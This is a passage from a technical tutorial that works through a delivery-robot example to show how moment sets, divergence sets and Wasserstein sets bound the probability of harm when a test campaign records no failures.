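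The campaign's margins are perfectly symmetric, but assuming symmetry in general would make contact exactly as likely as a margin of 10 metres, and nothing about the robot suggests that. Assuming a normal distribution is even harder to justify. Under that assumption, a margin of 2 metres or less would occur about three times in 100,000 episodes, but the engineer saw ten in 1,000. Nearly all of the difference between 2.19% and the last row comes from the assumption of normality, which her data contradict.

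### Several measurements at once

Safety may depend on several measurements together. Suppose a robot's position errors east and north each have mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the robot is safe while it is less than 1 metre from its planned position. The squared distance from that position is a quadratic that is at least 1 wherever the robot is unsafe. Its expected value is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so the upper probability of harm is 2%.

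For more complicated regions, a computer has to find the quadratic. Isii noted in the 1960s that the dual applies to any list of moments, but checking its conditions at every possible outcome is usually very hard. Bertsimas, Popescu and others showed that several cases reduce to semidefinite programs, which are optimization problems where certain matrices must have no negative eigenvalues. Standard software solves these efficiently.

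Vandenberghe, Boyd and Comanor (2007), in *Generalized Chebyshev Bounds via Semidefinite Programming*, treat a safe region defined by m quadratic inequalities xᵀAᵢx + 2bᵢᵀx + cᵢ < 0. Let x̄ be the mean vector and S the matrix of expected products, S = E[XXᵀ]. Written for harm, their dual problem is

$$\min_{Q,\,q,\,r,\,\tau}\;\operatorname{tr}(SQ)+2q^{\top}\bar{x}+r$$

subject to

$$\begin{bmatrix}Q&q\\q^{\top}&r\end{bmatrix}\succeq 0,\qquad \begin{bmatrix}Q-\tau_iA_i&q-\tau_ib_i\\(q-\tau_ib_i)^{\top}&r-1-\tau_ic_i\end{bmatrix}\succeq 0,\qquad \tau_i\ge 0,\qquad i=1,\dots,m.$$

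The objective is the expectation of the quadratic xᵀQx + 2qᵀx + r. The first matrix condition makes this quadratic nonnegative everywhere, and the others make it at least 1 wherever a safety inequality fails. In the paper's two-dimensional example, three straight lines and two curves bound the safe region. The probability of being inside it is at least 0.3992, so the upper probability of harm is about 60%. The worst-case distribution puts all its probability on six points, one inside the region and five on its boundary.

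*Semidefinite Programming and Multivariate Chebyshev Bounds* (Comanor, Vandenberghe and Boyd) uses the same program to bound the share of manufactured products that meet their tolerances and the chance that a receiver misreads a noisy signal. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) bounds CVaR for neural networks over a set of distributions with a known mean and covariance.

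In practice, the engineer estimates the mean and the covariance from data. Delage and Ye proposed a set in 2010 that allows for errors in both. With estimates μ̂ and Σ̂, it contains the distributions that satisfy

$$(\mathbb{E}[Z]-\hat\mu)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbb{E}[Z]-\hat\mu)\le\gamma_1,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\hat\mu)(Z-\hat\mu)^{\top}\big]\preceq\gamma_2\hat\Sigma.$$

The first condition keeps the true mean within an ellipsoid around the estimate, and the second caps the spread. The set is convex because Delage and Ye measure the spread around the fixed point μ̂. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Delage and Ye showed that γ₁ and γ₂ can be tuned so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence.

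For the robot, γ₁ = 0.01 lets the mean move by a tenth of a standard deviation, to as low as 4.925 metres. With γ₂ = 1.1, the average squared distance from 5 can be as high as 0.616. Cantelli's inequality gives 2.45% at the worst permitted combination, so modest errors in the moments loosen this bound only slightly.

### Certification under stated information

Owhadi and colleagues built a certification method on these ideas. An engineer lists everything she is prepared to assume about a system and computes the lowest and highest probabilities of failure consistent with these assumptions. She certifies the system if the highest is at most the harm level α and rejects it if the lowest is above α. Otherwise she cannot decide. If α = 1% and she assumes only the mean and variance of the margin, she cannot decide whether to certify the delivery robot, because its lower probability of harm is 0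 and its upper probability is 2.19%.

Owhadi and colleagues' main example is a steel ball 1.8 millimetres across, fired at a steel plate. The plate is between 1.52 and 2.67 millimetres thick, and the ball travels at 2.1 to 2.8 kilometres per second and strikes at up to 30 degrees from head-on. They take the gunner's point of view, so failure means that the ball makes no hole. They assume that thickness, speed and angle are independent and that the average hole area is between 5.5 and 7.5 square millimetres. A formula fitted to 56 experiments gives the hole area for each combination of the three inputs.

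| Information assumed beyond independence and the average area | Upper bound on failure |
|---|---|
| Largest effect of each input, using McDiarmid's inequality | 66.4% |
| Largest effect of each input, using the best possible bound | 43.7% |
| The whole formula | 37.9% |
| The formula, and a median angle of 15 degrees | 36.5% |
| The formula, and a median speed of 2.45 km/s | 30.0% |
| The formula, and an angle of exactly 30 degrees | 28.0% |
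| The formula, and inputs spread uniformly over their ranges | 3.8% |

McDiarmid's inequality is a standard bound on how far a function of independent inputs can deviate from its mean. Replacing it with the best bound under the same assumptions lowers the figure from 66.4% to 43.7%. The drop from 28.0% to 3.8%, by contrast, requires complete knowledge of how the inputs vary. Owhadi and colleagues rightly insist that this gap reflects missing information and that no better calculation would close it.

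The engineer can also use the worst case to see which measurements would help. In the worst case for the 37.9% bound, the ball always hits head-on at 2.289 kilometres per second, and the plate has its greatest thickness 37.9% of the time and its smallest otherwise. Narrowing the range of speeds around 2.289 would leave the bound unchanged, while better control of the thickness should lower it. Owhadi and colleagues extend this reasoning to choosing the next experiment. They consider measuring how often the speed is at least 2.45 kilometres per second. If the acceptable failure probability is 30%, any result above 59.9% would show that the system is safe. If the acceptable probability is 10%, the result would have to exceed 90%.

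Independence makes this set non-convex, since a mixture of two distributions with independent inputs generally has dependent ones. It is therefore not a credal set, although its convex hull has the same upper probability of failure. Non-convexity also makes the worst case harder to compute. Owhadi and colleagues prove that they need to consider at most two values of each input, but they search the remaining candidates with a genetic algorithm, which is not guaranteed to find the maximum. A search over distributions that stops too soon underestimates the worst case, which is dangerous in a certificate, whereas stopping a search over quadratics too soon only loosens the bound. Later work on the same kind of problem, *A Learning-Based Optimal Uncertainty Quantification Method and Its Application to Ballistic Impact* (2022), describes a trade-off between economical certification and the amount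 of computation, because tighter bounds take more of it.

### Why more data does not close the gap

Vandenberghe and colleagues concede that the worst-case distribution will often be unrealistic in applications and the bound too conservative. For the robot, the worst case is the two-point distribution, which would produce about 22 contacts on average in a thousand episodes. The chance of it producing none is about 1 in 4 billion. The engineer's data all but rule this distribution out, yet it stays in the moment set because its mean and variance are correct.

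The 95% bound from counting contacts, 0.30%, is about a seventh of the moment bound and does not require her to know the mean or variance. With a million clean episodes in the same proportions, the counting bound would fall to 0.0003%. The moment bound would still be 2.19%, because more data only makes the estimates of the mean and variance more precise.

The bound falls only if the robot's behaviour changes. Lowering it to 0.30% with the same mean would require reducing the standard deviation from 0.75 to 0.27 metres. Owhadi and colleagues cite an aviation limit of one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. Certifying a limit of one contact per billion episodes from the mean and variance alone would require a standard deviation of about 0.16 millimetres.

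The engineer can tighten the bound by adding more moments, such as the fourth moment about 5, which averages 2 in the campaign. The function ((z − 5)/5)⁴ is 1 at contact and never negative, so its expectation, 2/625, lowers the bound to 0.32%. But the twenty most extreme episodes contribute 81% of the measured fourth moment, and a true contact rate of 0.1% would add 0.625 to the true one, even though 37% of campaigns would record no contact. The tighter bound therefore relies on a moment that a campaign without contacts measures badly.

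## Bounding harm with Kullback–Leibler divergence

A KL set can shrink as the engineer's data accumulate, unlike the moment set, whose bound for the robot stays at 2.19%. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, observe that KL sets have attracted more attention in robust optimization than any other set built around a centre. But KL sets are easy to misuse for a harm that nobody has observed, because the bound can be 0 or nearly 1% depending on the order of the divergence's two arguments.

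### Reweighting outcomes

Let P be the centre and Q another distribution on the same finite list of outcomes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_{z} Q(z)\,\ln\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}.$$

The ratio Q(z)/P(z) is the factor by which Q changes the weight of outcome z. The divergence is the average under Q of the logarithms of these factors. It is 0 if Q equals P and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. For continuous outcomes, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum.

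In the test campaign, 1% of episodes had a margin of 2 metres. Suppose Q doubles that share to 2% and scales every other share down by 0.98/0.99. The divergence is 0.02 ln 2 + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.99), or 0.0039 nats. Swapping P and Q gives 0.0031 nats, so the direction matters a little. With a radius of 0.01 nats, the set contains distributions in which the share of 2-metre episodes is as high as 2.7%.

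### The dual problem

The worst-case expected loss over a KL set is a maximum over infinitely many distributions, but it equals a minimum over a single positive number λ:

$$\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

Half of this follows from an inequality that Donsker and Varadhan used in their work on large deviations. For any bounded function f,

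$$\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{f}\big].$$

To prove it, we rewrite the expectation under P as one under Q, which divides the exponential by Q(z)/P(z), and then apply Jensen's inequality to the logarithm. Setting f = ℓ/λ and multiplying by λ gives a bound on the expected loss. Since the divergence is at most r for every member of the set, the bound holds for all of them, for any λ. Kuhn and colleagues prove that if the radius is positive, the bound with the best λ equals the worst-case expected loss over the set.

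The worst-case distribution multiplies each probability by a factor proportional to exp(ℓ(z)/λ), so outcomes with larger losses gain more weight. At delivery site A, for example, the loss at full speed is 10 if a person steps into the path, 5 if a person passes close by, and 0 if the path is clear, with probabilities of 1%, 9% and 90%. With a radius of 0.01 nats, the best λ is about 13.9, and the worst-case probabilities are 1.96%, 12.29% and 85.75%. The expected loss rises from 0.55 to 0.81.

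Financial mathematicians know the right side of the dual as entropic value at risk. Ahmadi-Javid introduced it in 2011 as the tightest bound on extreme losses that Chernoff's inequality can give. Like CVaR, it has a tail fraction τ, which corresponds to a radius of ln(1/τ). A radius of 0.01 nats means a tail fraction of 99%, so the set might seem to stay close to its centre.

The KL set contains every reweighting that CVaR with the same tail fraction τ allows, because CVaR caps every factor at 1/τ, which keeps the average logarithm at or below ln(1/τ). Since the KL set limits only this average, it also contains distributions that multiply the probability of a rare outcome by a much larger factor, as a rare outcome contributes little to the average. If harm has a probability of 0.1% under the centre, CVaR at this tail fraction can raise it to at most 0.101%, while the KL set can raise it to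 as much as about 0.82%.

### One equation for a harm event

Suppose that harm has probability p under the centre and q under some other distribution. The cheapest way to reach q is to multiply the probability of every harmful outcome by q/p and that of every harmless one by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Uneven factors within either group would increase the divergence without changing the probability of harm. The upper probability of harm is therefore the largest q that satisfies

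$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}=r,$$

unless r is at least ln(1/p), in which case it is 1. The number of possible outcomes and the shape of the distribution make no difference.

To use this equation, the engineer needs a centre that gives contact a positive probability. One simple choice is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary episode with contact and one without. After a thousand clean episodes, it puts the probability of contact at 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. With a radius of 0.01 nats, a few trials on a calculator lead to q = 0.82%:

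- The harm term is 0.00816 × ln 8.16, or 0.0171.
- The other term is 0.99184 × ln(0.99184/0.999), or −0.0071.

They add up to 0.0100. The worst case multiplies the probability of contact by about eight and lowers the probability of everything else by less than 1%.

The dual gives the same answer, and an auditor can check it without solving anything. For a harm event, it is

$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+\lambda\ln\big(1-p+p\,e^{1/\lambda}\big)\Big\}.$$

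At λ = 0.5 the expression is 0.005 + 0.5 × ln(1.00639), or 0.818%, which is within a few thousandths of a percentage point of the optimum. At λ = 1 it is 1.17%, a valid but looser bound. The engineer could also fix q and solve for p. To keep the upper probability at or below 1% with this radius, she needs a centre probability of at most 0.16%. In this way, a chance constraint over a KL set becomes a stricter chance constraint under the centre.

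The bound depends only weakly on p, the probability of contact under the centre. If p were one in a million, the upper probability would still be 0.16%. The bound would be only about five times smaller than before, although p would be a thousand times smaller, because p enters the equation mainly through its logarithm. The choice of radius therefore matters at least as much as the value of p.

### The two directions

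If the engineer centres her set on the empirical distribution instead, p is 0. KL(Q‖centre) is then infinite for any Q that gives contact a positive probability, because it includes the logarithm of a positive number divided by 0. The set excludes every such Q, so the upper probability of harm is exactly 0 at every finite radius, as with CVaR. She might take a large radius as a sign of caution and not notice that it has no effect on this bound.

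In the opposite direction, KL(centre‖Q), the average runs over the centre's probabilities. Contact contributes nothing to it, since its weight is 0. If Q gives contact probability q and scales every observed share down by 1 − q, the divergence is ln(1/(1 − q)). Setting this equal to r gives

$$q = 1-e^{-r}.$$

With a radius of 0.01 nats, the upper probability of harm is 0.995%.

| Radius r (nats) | KL(Q‖centre), p = 0.1% | KL(Q‖centre), p = 0 | KL(centre‖Q), p = 0 |
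|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.15% | 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 0.27% | 0 | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 0.82% | 0 | 0.995% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 0 | 9.5% |

A robot at the edge of the set has probability exp(−Nr) of completing N episodes without contact. For a thousand episodes and a radius of 0.01 nats, that is about 1 in 22,000, so the set still includes robots that would almost never complete all thousand without contact. A radius of about 0.003 nats would match the 0.30% bound from counting.

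Kuhn and colleagues call this second kind of set a likelihood set, and other writers name it after Burg entropy. If the outcomes are discrete, it contains exactly the distributions that give the observed data at least a chosen likelihood. It helps to check which set a theorem covers, because theorems about "KL ambiguity sets" are usually about KL(Q‖centre), which is useless for a harm that has never occurred in the tests.

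Both directions belong to a larger family, the φ-divergences, which average a convex function φ of the ratio Q(z)/P(z) under the centre P. Whether unseen harm counts depends on how fast φ grows. For KL(Q‖centre), φ(s) is s ln s − s + 1, which eventually becomes steeper than any straight line, so the divergence is infinite if Q puts probability where the centre has none. For KL(centre‖Q), φ(s) is −ln s + s − 1, whose slope never exceeds 1, so putting probability there adds only a finite amount to the divergence. In the general dual that Kuhn and colleagues derive, there is a constraint involving the largest loss over all possible outcomes if φ grows at a bounded rate. Otherwise, losses at outcomes to which the centre gives no probability drop out of the problem.

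### When margins are continuous

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn raise a more fundamental objection. They argue that every distribution in a KL set around the empirical distribution must give positive probability to each observed value. If the true distribution has a density, as a distribution of distances presumably does, it gives probability 0 to any single value, so the set never contains it, whatever the data. If an engineer relies on the set to contain the true distribution with 95% confidence, the actual confidence is 0.

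Their argument applies to KL(centre‖Q), which is infinite if Q gives an observed value zero probability. With KL(Q‖centre), the set excludes the true distribution for a different reason: its members can put probability only on observed values. Switching to KL(centre‖Q) therefore allows for unseen harm but doesn't answer the objection.

Grouping the margins into bins solves this problem, because the truth is then a finite list of bin probabilities, which a set of positive radius can contain. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, describe this as the typical setup for divergences. Two bins, contact and no contact, are enough to certify against contact. The only unknown is the contact rate, and the likelihood set around a clean campaign contains every rate from 0 to 1 − exp(−r). A set defined by KL(Q‖centre) still excludes every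 positive contact rate, because the centre's contact bin is empty. Binning also loses information if the loss is graded, since the engineer has to assign every outcome in a bin the worst loss in that bin.

Another reply is to centre the set on a smooth distribution. Chen and colleagues list two kinds: a distribution from a parametric family fitted to the data, and a Bayesian posterior predictive, which averages such distributions, weighted by their plausibility given the data. If the centre has a density, the set can contain other distributions with densities, and contact can have positive probability under the centre. But that probability comes from the model, and so does the assurance that the true distribution is close to the centre.

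In the test campaign, a normal centre with mean 5 and variance 0.56 gives a margin of 0 or less a probability of about 1 in 85 billion. With a radius of 0.01 nats, the upper probability of harm is about 0.06%, a fifth of the bound from counting. The engineer can't rely on this lower figure, because her ten episodes at 2 metres contradict the normal distribution. If margins of 2 metres or less have a true probability of 1%, the two-outcome equation implies that the true distribution is at least 0.048 nats from the centre, which is outside her set. A smooth centre makes it possible for the set to contain the true distribution, but she still has to check whether it does.

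The last reply is that the set need not contain the true distribution. A certifier needs a valid upper bound on only one expectation, the probability of harm, and the bound is valid if some distribution in the set has an expected loss at least as high as the true one. A discrete distribution can meet this condition even when the true distribution is continuous. Statisticians developed the idea as empirical likelihood, starting with Owen in 1988. Kuhn and colleagues report that Lam showed in 2019 that, for a fixed error level and in the limit of large samples, a likelihood set whose radius shrinks like 1/N gives the least conservative upper confidence bound on an expected loss. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong extended such guarantees to other φ-divergences in 2021. In the same year, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved a similar result for a constant radius r, with an error level that falls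 like exp(−rN).

This reply is persuasive for ordinary losses, since most users of DRO care about one expected loss rather than the whole distribution. It is weaker for rare harms, because a thousand episodes are not a large sample for an event that occurred in none of them. The usual large-sample radius for a one-sided 95% bound would give the clean campaign an upper probability of only 0.14%, whereas a bound computed directly from the count is 0.30%. A robot with a contact rate of 0.2% would have a clean campaign about 13% of the time, so the smaller bound can fall below the true rate far more often than the 5% that a 95% bound allows.

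### Total variation and chi-squared

The engineer could measure the discrepancy from the centre in other ways. Total variation distance gives the simplest bound. As in the earlier allowance for distribution shift, a radius of δ adds δ to the probability of harm:

$$q = p+\delta,$$

up to a maximum of 1. For general losses, Kuhn and colleagues give the worst case as δ times the largest possible loss plus 1 − δ times the CVaR over the worst 1 − δ of cases. Chen and colleagues explain the two terms as two moves by an adversary, who deletes some of the low-loss outcomes and adds the same amount of probability at the worst one. Huber's contamination model allows only the addition. For harm the difference is negligible: with p = 0.1% and a fraction of 0.01, contamination gives 1.099% and total variation 1.1%.

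Pearson's chi-squared divergence averages the squared change (Q(z)/P(z) − 1)² under the centre. A variational formula in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues limits how far any expectation can move. The squared change in the expectation of a function is at most the divergence times the variance of that function under the centre. The indicator of harm has variance p(1 − p), which gives

$$q = p+\sqrt{r\,p(1-p)}$$

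as long as this does not exceed 1. If p is 0, the variance is 0 too, and the bound fails in the same way as KL(Q‖centre). Swapping the arguments gives Neyman's version, which allows unseen harm.

| Set of radius 0.01 | Upper probability of harm, p = 0.1% | Upper probability of harm, p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, Pearson | 0.42% | 0 |
| KL(Q‖centre) | 0.82% | 0 |
| Total variation | 1.10% | 1.00% |
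| Chi-squared, Neyman | 1.18% | 0.990% |
| KL(centre‖Q) | 1.35% | 0.995% |

The low figure for Pearson's chi-squared doesn't make it the better method, because a radius of 0.01 means something different in each row and a smaller bound may only reflect a smaller set. The KL divergence of Q from the centre never exceeds Pearson's divergence, so the KL set contains the chi-squared set of the same radius. Converting between divergences can also loosen the bound. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that two distributions within 0.01 nats of each other have a total variation distance of at most √(0.01/2), or 0.071. An engineer who used only that fact would report a bound of 7.2% instead of 0.82%.

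The entries for total variation depend on whether members of the set may put probability where the centre has none. Kuhn and colleagues point out that most of the literature on these sets forbids this. With that restriction, the last column would show 0 for total variation as well. Software that allows only the observed episodes as possible outcomes imposes the same restriction, perhaps without the user realizing it.

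### What a divergence ignores

Gao and Kleywegt criticize both directions of the KL divergence. They consider KL(Q‖centre) too narrow because it rules out unobserved outcomes. With KL(centre‖Q), how much probability can move to an unobserved event depends only on the radius, not on how extreme the event is. In the test campaign, the bound of 0.995% for contact is also the bound for a margin of exactly 3 metres, which no episode recorded either. The bound for contact would be the same if every episode had ended with the robot at least 9 metres from the nearest person.

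They illustrate the problem with a photograph. A camera that loses contrast records a greyer version of the true image, and each image has a histogram of brightness levels from 0 to 255. A third image is so dark that hardly any detail is visible. With the recorded histogram as the centre, the KL divergence is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL set large enough to include the true image also includes the dark one. The Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far each pixel's brightness has to move, is 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one.

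The example is designed to favour Wasserstein distance, since losing contrast shifts every pixel by a modest amount. When a robot fails to detect a person, the outcome may jump from a margin of 5 metres to contact, and in that case the distance between the two outcomes is a poor guide to how likely the failure is. But if small margins and contacts have the same causes, a divergence discards useful evidence by treating episodes with margins of 2 metres and 8 metres alike.

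## Bounding harm with Wasserstein distance

A Wasserstein set limits how far probability may move from the recorded outcomes. Its bound on harm therefore depends on how close those outcomes came to being harmful, whereas the bound from a KL set does not.

### Moving probability between outcomes

A coupling, or transport plan, of two distributions P and Q is a joint distribution π of a pair (X, Y) in which X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q. It specifies how much of the probability at each outcome x goes to each outcome y. The ground metric d(x, y) is the cost of moving one unit of probability from x to y. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

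$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[d(X,Y)],$$

where Π(P, Q) is the set of all couplings of P and Q.

For the delivery robot, the natural cost is the difference between two margins in metres. Suppose Q is the empirical distribution of the test campaign with five of the ten 2-metre episodes changed to contacts. One plan moves those five episodes by 2 metres each, at an average cost of 10/1,000, or 0.01 metres. Another moves five episodes from 4 metres to contact and replaces them with five from 2 metres, at an average cost of 0.03 metres. The distance is the lowest average cost of any plan, which is 0.01 metres.

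The Wasserstein set of radius ε contains every distribution within distance ε of the centre. Its members can put probability on outcomes that nobody has observed, and they can have densities. If the engineer rounds her margins to the nearest centimetre, no margin moves by more than half a centimetre, so the rounded distribution is within 0.005 metres of a continuous original. The KL divergence between the two is infinite in both directions. The radius here is a length in metres, so ε = 0.01 allows an average displacement of up to one centimetre. We assume for now that the engineer has a good reason for that figure.

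### The dual problem

Let x₁, …, x_N be the recorded outcomes. Take any Q in the set and a plan π that reaches it at an average cost of at most ε. For any λ ≥ 0, the unspent budget times λ cannot be negative, so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Y)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell(Y)]+\lambda\big(\varepsilon-\mathbb{E}_\pi[d(X,Y)]\big)\;=\;\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(Y)-\lambda d(X,Y)\big].$$

Probability that starts at xᵢ can contribute no more than the largest value of ℓ(y) − λd(xᵢ, y) over all outcomes y. Averaging these largest values gives a bound that no longer depends on Q. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prove that the best λ makes it exact:

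$$\sup_{W(\hat P_N,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sup_{y}\big[\ell(y)-\lambda d(x_i,y)\big]\Big\}.$$

Gao and Kleywegt independently proved a very similar result. Both results require a loss that never jumps down at a limit point, and the indicator of contact meets this condition. λ is the penalty per metre for moving a data point, so a move is worthwhile only if it raises the loss by more than λ times the distance moved.

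The formula simplifies for a Lipschitz loss, which changes by at most L per unit of distance. When λ = L, moving a point never raises the loss by more than the penalty Ld(xᵢ, y), so the largest value of ℓ(y) − Ld(xᵢ, y) is ℓ(xᵢ). The worst case is therefore at most the empirical mean plus εL. It equals that sum if the loss keeps rising at slope L for as far as the Wasserstein ball lets the data move. With a loss of 10 minus the margin, L is 1, the empirical mean is 5 and the worst case is 5.01.

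The indicator of contact has no finite slope, because it jumps from 0 to 1. The engineer can replace it with a ramp that is 1 at contact and falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of 2 metres. Like the quadratic used for moment sets, the ramp is never below the indicator, and an auditor can check it just as easily. Its slope is 1/2 and its average over the campaign is 0, so the upper probability of harm is at most 0 + 0.01 × 1/2, or 0.5%. A ramp that ends at 1 metre gives a bound of 1%, and one that ends at 4 metres gives 0.75%.

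Choosing the best ramp is the same as solving the dual for a harm event. If dist(xᵢ, H) is the distance from an episode to the nearest harmful outcome, that dual is

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\,1-\lambda\,\mathrm{dist}(x_i,H)\big)\Big\}.$$

For the robot, with λ between 1/4 and 1/2, only the ten episodes at 2 metres contribute to the sum, and the expression is 0.01 − 0.01λ. Above 1/2, no episode contributes, and the expression is 0.01λ. The minimum is at λ = 1/2, where both formulas give 0.005, so no ramp can give a bound below 0.5%.

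### Sorting the episodes

The engineer can get the same number without any optimization. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, describe the worst case as the result of a greedy procedure:

1. Calculate each episode's distance to the nearest harmful outcome. Episodes that ended in harm have distance 0.
2. Sort the episodes from the nearest to the farthest.
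3. Move them to harm in that order until the total distance reaches Nε. If the budget runs out partway through an episode, move only the fraction that it covers.
4. Divide the number of episodes now at harm by N.

With ε = 0.01 metres, the robot's budget is 10 metre-episodes. Moving one of the nearest episodes to contact uses 2 metre-episodes, so the budget is enough to move five, and the bound is 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

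| Radius ε (m) | Budget (metre-episodes) | Episodes moved to contact | Upper probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | half of one at 2 m | 0.05% |
| 0.006 | 6 | 3 at 2 m | 0.30% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 5 at 2 m | 0.50% |
| 0.02 | 20 | 10 at 2 m | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 at 2 m, 20 at 4 m | 3.0% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 at 2 m, 190 at 4 m, 44 at 5 m | 24.4% |
| 5 | 5,000 | all | 100% |

The multiplier λ measures how sensitive the certificate is to the radius. Up to a radius of 2 centimetres, each extra millimetre adds 0.05 percentage points to the certificate. Beyond 2 centimetres, each extra millimetre adds half as much, because the next episodes are twice as far from contact.

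The engineer can instead fix the harm level α and check whether the robot meets it. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann prove that it does exactly when the αN episodes nearest to harm are at least ε/α away from it on average. For α = 1% and ε = 0.01, that is 1 metre. The nearest ten episodes average 2 metres, so the robot passes, and it would still pass if the radius ε were doubled to 0.02.

If the centre is a smooth distribution, Blanchet and Murthy show that the upper probability of harm is the centre's own probability of an enlarged harm event, which includes every outcome within 1/λ of harm at the best λ. Suppose the centre spread margins evenly from 0 to 10 metres. Moving all the probability below a margin u to contact would require a radius of u²/20, so a radius of 0.01 would allow u = 0.45 metres and the bound would be 4.5%. In the test campaign, 1/λ is 2 metres, but ten episodes lie exactly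 at that distance and moving all of them would require twice the available radius, so only half of their probability moves.

### When the calculation is hard

Sorting is fast, so any difficulty lies in finding the distances. If harm means violating at least one of several linear limits, the engineer uses a simple formula to compute the distance to each limit and takes the smallest. For other losses, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that the worst case can be computed with a finite convex program if the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. The program is linear if the ground metric is the sum or the maximum of the coordinate differences and the loss is either the maximum of finitely many linear functions or the indicator of a closed region with flat sides. Earlier methods relied on global optimization, with no guarantee of finding the maximum.

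The duality theorem of Blanchet and Murthy covers much more general outcomes, including whole random paths, but the engineer still has to solve the inner maximization at every data point. If the outcomes are camera images and a neural network steers the robot, she has to find the smallest change to each image that would cause a contact. A search that stops too soon overestimates this distance and makes the bound too low. If it reported 2 metres for episodes that were 1 metre from harm, she would certify a bound of 0.5% instead of 1%. A proven lower limit on each distance is safe to use, since it can only raise the bound.

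A network of 50 components that can each work or fail has about 10¹⁵ possible states, too many to list. *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties* (Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim, 2021) avoids listing them by solving a conservative approximation that can be tightened step by step. Choosing a design that satisfies a harm bound is harder than checking whether a given design does, and is NP-hard in general.

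### The worst case as a list of scenarios

The procedure also produces a worst-case distribution, which the engineer can read as a list of episodes to inspect. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) sorts data points into those that are already unsafe, those that move, those too far away to move, and at most one that splits. Gao and Kleywegt show that, whenever a worst case exists for N data points, one has at most N + 1 outcomes, so the list needs at most one more entry than the test log.

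In the robot example, the worst case moves five episodes from 2 metres to contact. The ten nearest episodes are tied at 2 metres, so she should look at all ten and ask what would have turned each one into a contact. Suppose that in eight of them the person stood behind a fixed glass wall, making contact impossible. She can then treat those eight as unable to end in harm, but only if the wall will also be there in deployment. Moving the other two to contact uses 4 metre-episodes of the budget, the remaining 6 are enough to move one and a half episodes from 4 metres, and the bound falls to 0.35%.

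If the wall had explained only four of the ten, the bound would have stayed at 0.5%, because the remaining six are still more than the budget can move. So she can also use the list to see which investigations could change the certificate. The list doesn't predict how the robot will fail, since a contact could just as well come from a sequence of events unlike any of the ten.

### Rare events under KL and Wasserstein sets

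Changing the test campaign shows how a KL(centre‖Q) set and a Wasserstein set differ in their treatment of unseen harm:

| Test campaign | KL(centre‖Q), r = 0.01 nats | Wasserstein, ε = 0.01 m |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.995% | 0.50% |
| Ten nearest episodes at 0.5 m instead of 2 m | 0.995% | 1.13% |
| Every episode at 9 m | 0.995% | 0.11% |

Nats and metres are different units, so comparing values along a row doesn't show which set is tighter. The important comparison is how each column changes with the data. The Wasserstein bound rises when the robot's near misses get closer and falls when the robot stays farther away.

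Subramanyam and colleagues tested whether this helps in a small network. Supplies flow through three intermediate nodes, each of which may fail, and a planner pays for capacity in advance and pays a heavy penalty for unmet demand. A planner who relied on observed frequencies needed at least 1,000 observations to get within 5% of the best possible cost. Plans made with a Wasserstein set of radius 0.001 and a ground metric that counted failed nodes were much better and varied less from one sample to the next. Plans made with a total variation set were no better than those based on frequencies, whatever the radius.

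The total variation set did badly because its worst case adds probability only to the most expensive state, in which every node fails. Extra capacity is presumably useless in that state, so the planner learns nothing about single failures, which she could have prepared for. But the example favours the counting metric because the nodes fail independently, which makes single failures the most likely kind. Subramanyam and colleagues warn that failures in real power networks tend to cascade. In a cascade, the step from one failure to three may be much shorter than the counting metric makes it.

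### The ground metric as a safety assumption

A Wasserstein bound is therefore only as good as its ground metric. Subramanyam and colleagues ask that outcomes close together under the metric have similar probabilities, and that rarer outcomes lie farther from normal operation. An engineer cannot verify either property from a campaign without contacts, because both concern the probabilities of events she has not seen. She has to defend the metric as she would any other safety assumption.

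The problem is clearest when she records more than one quantity. Suppose she also counts it as harm if the robot's detector loses sight of a person for a full second, and the longest such dropout in every test episode was 0.5 seconds. She now has to choose how many metres, w, to treat as equivalent to one second. Each episode is then 0.5w metres from a one-second dropout, and its distance to harm is the smaller of 0.5w and its margin.

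| Cost of one second, w (m) | Distance to a one-second dropout (m) | Upper probability of harm, ε = 0.01 m |
|---|---|---|
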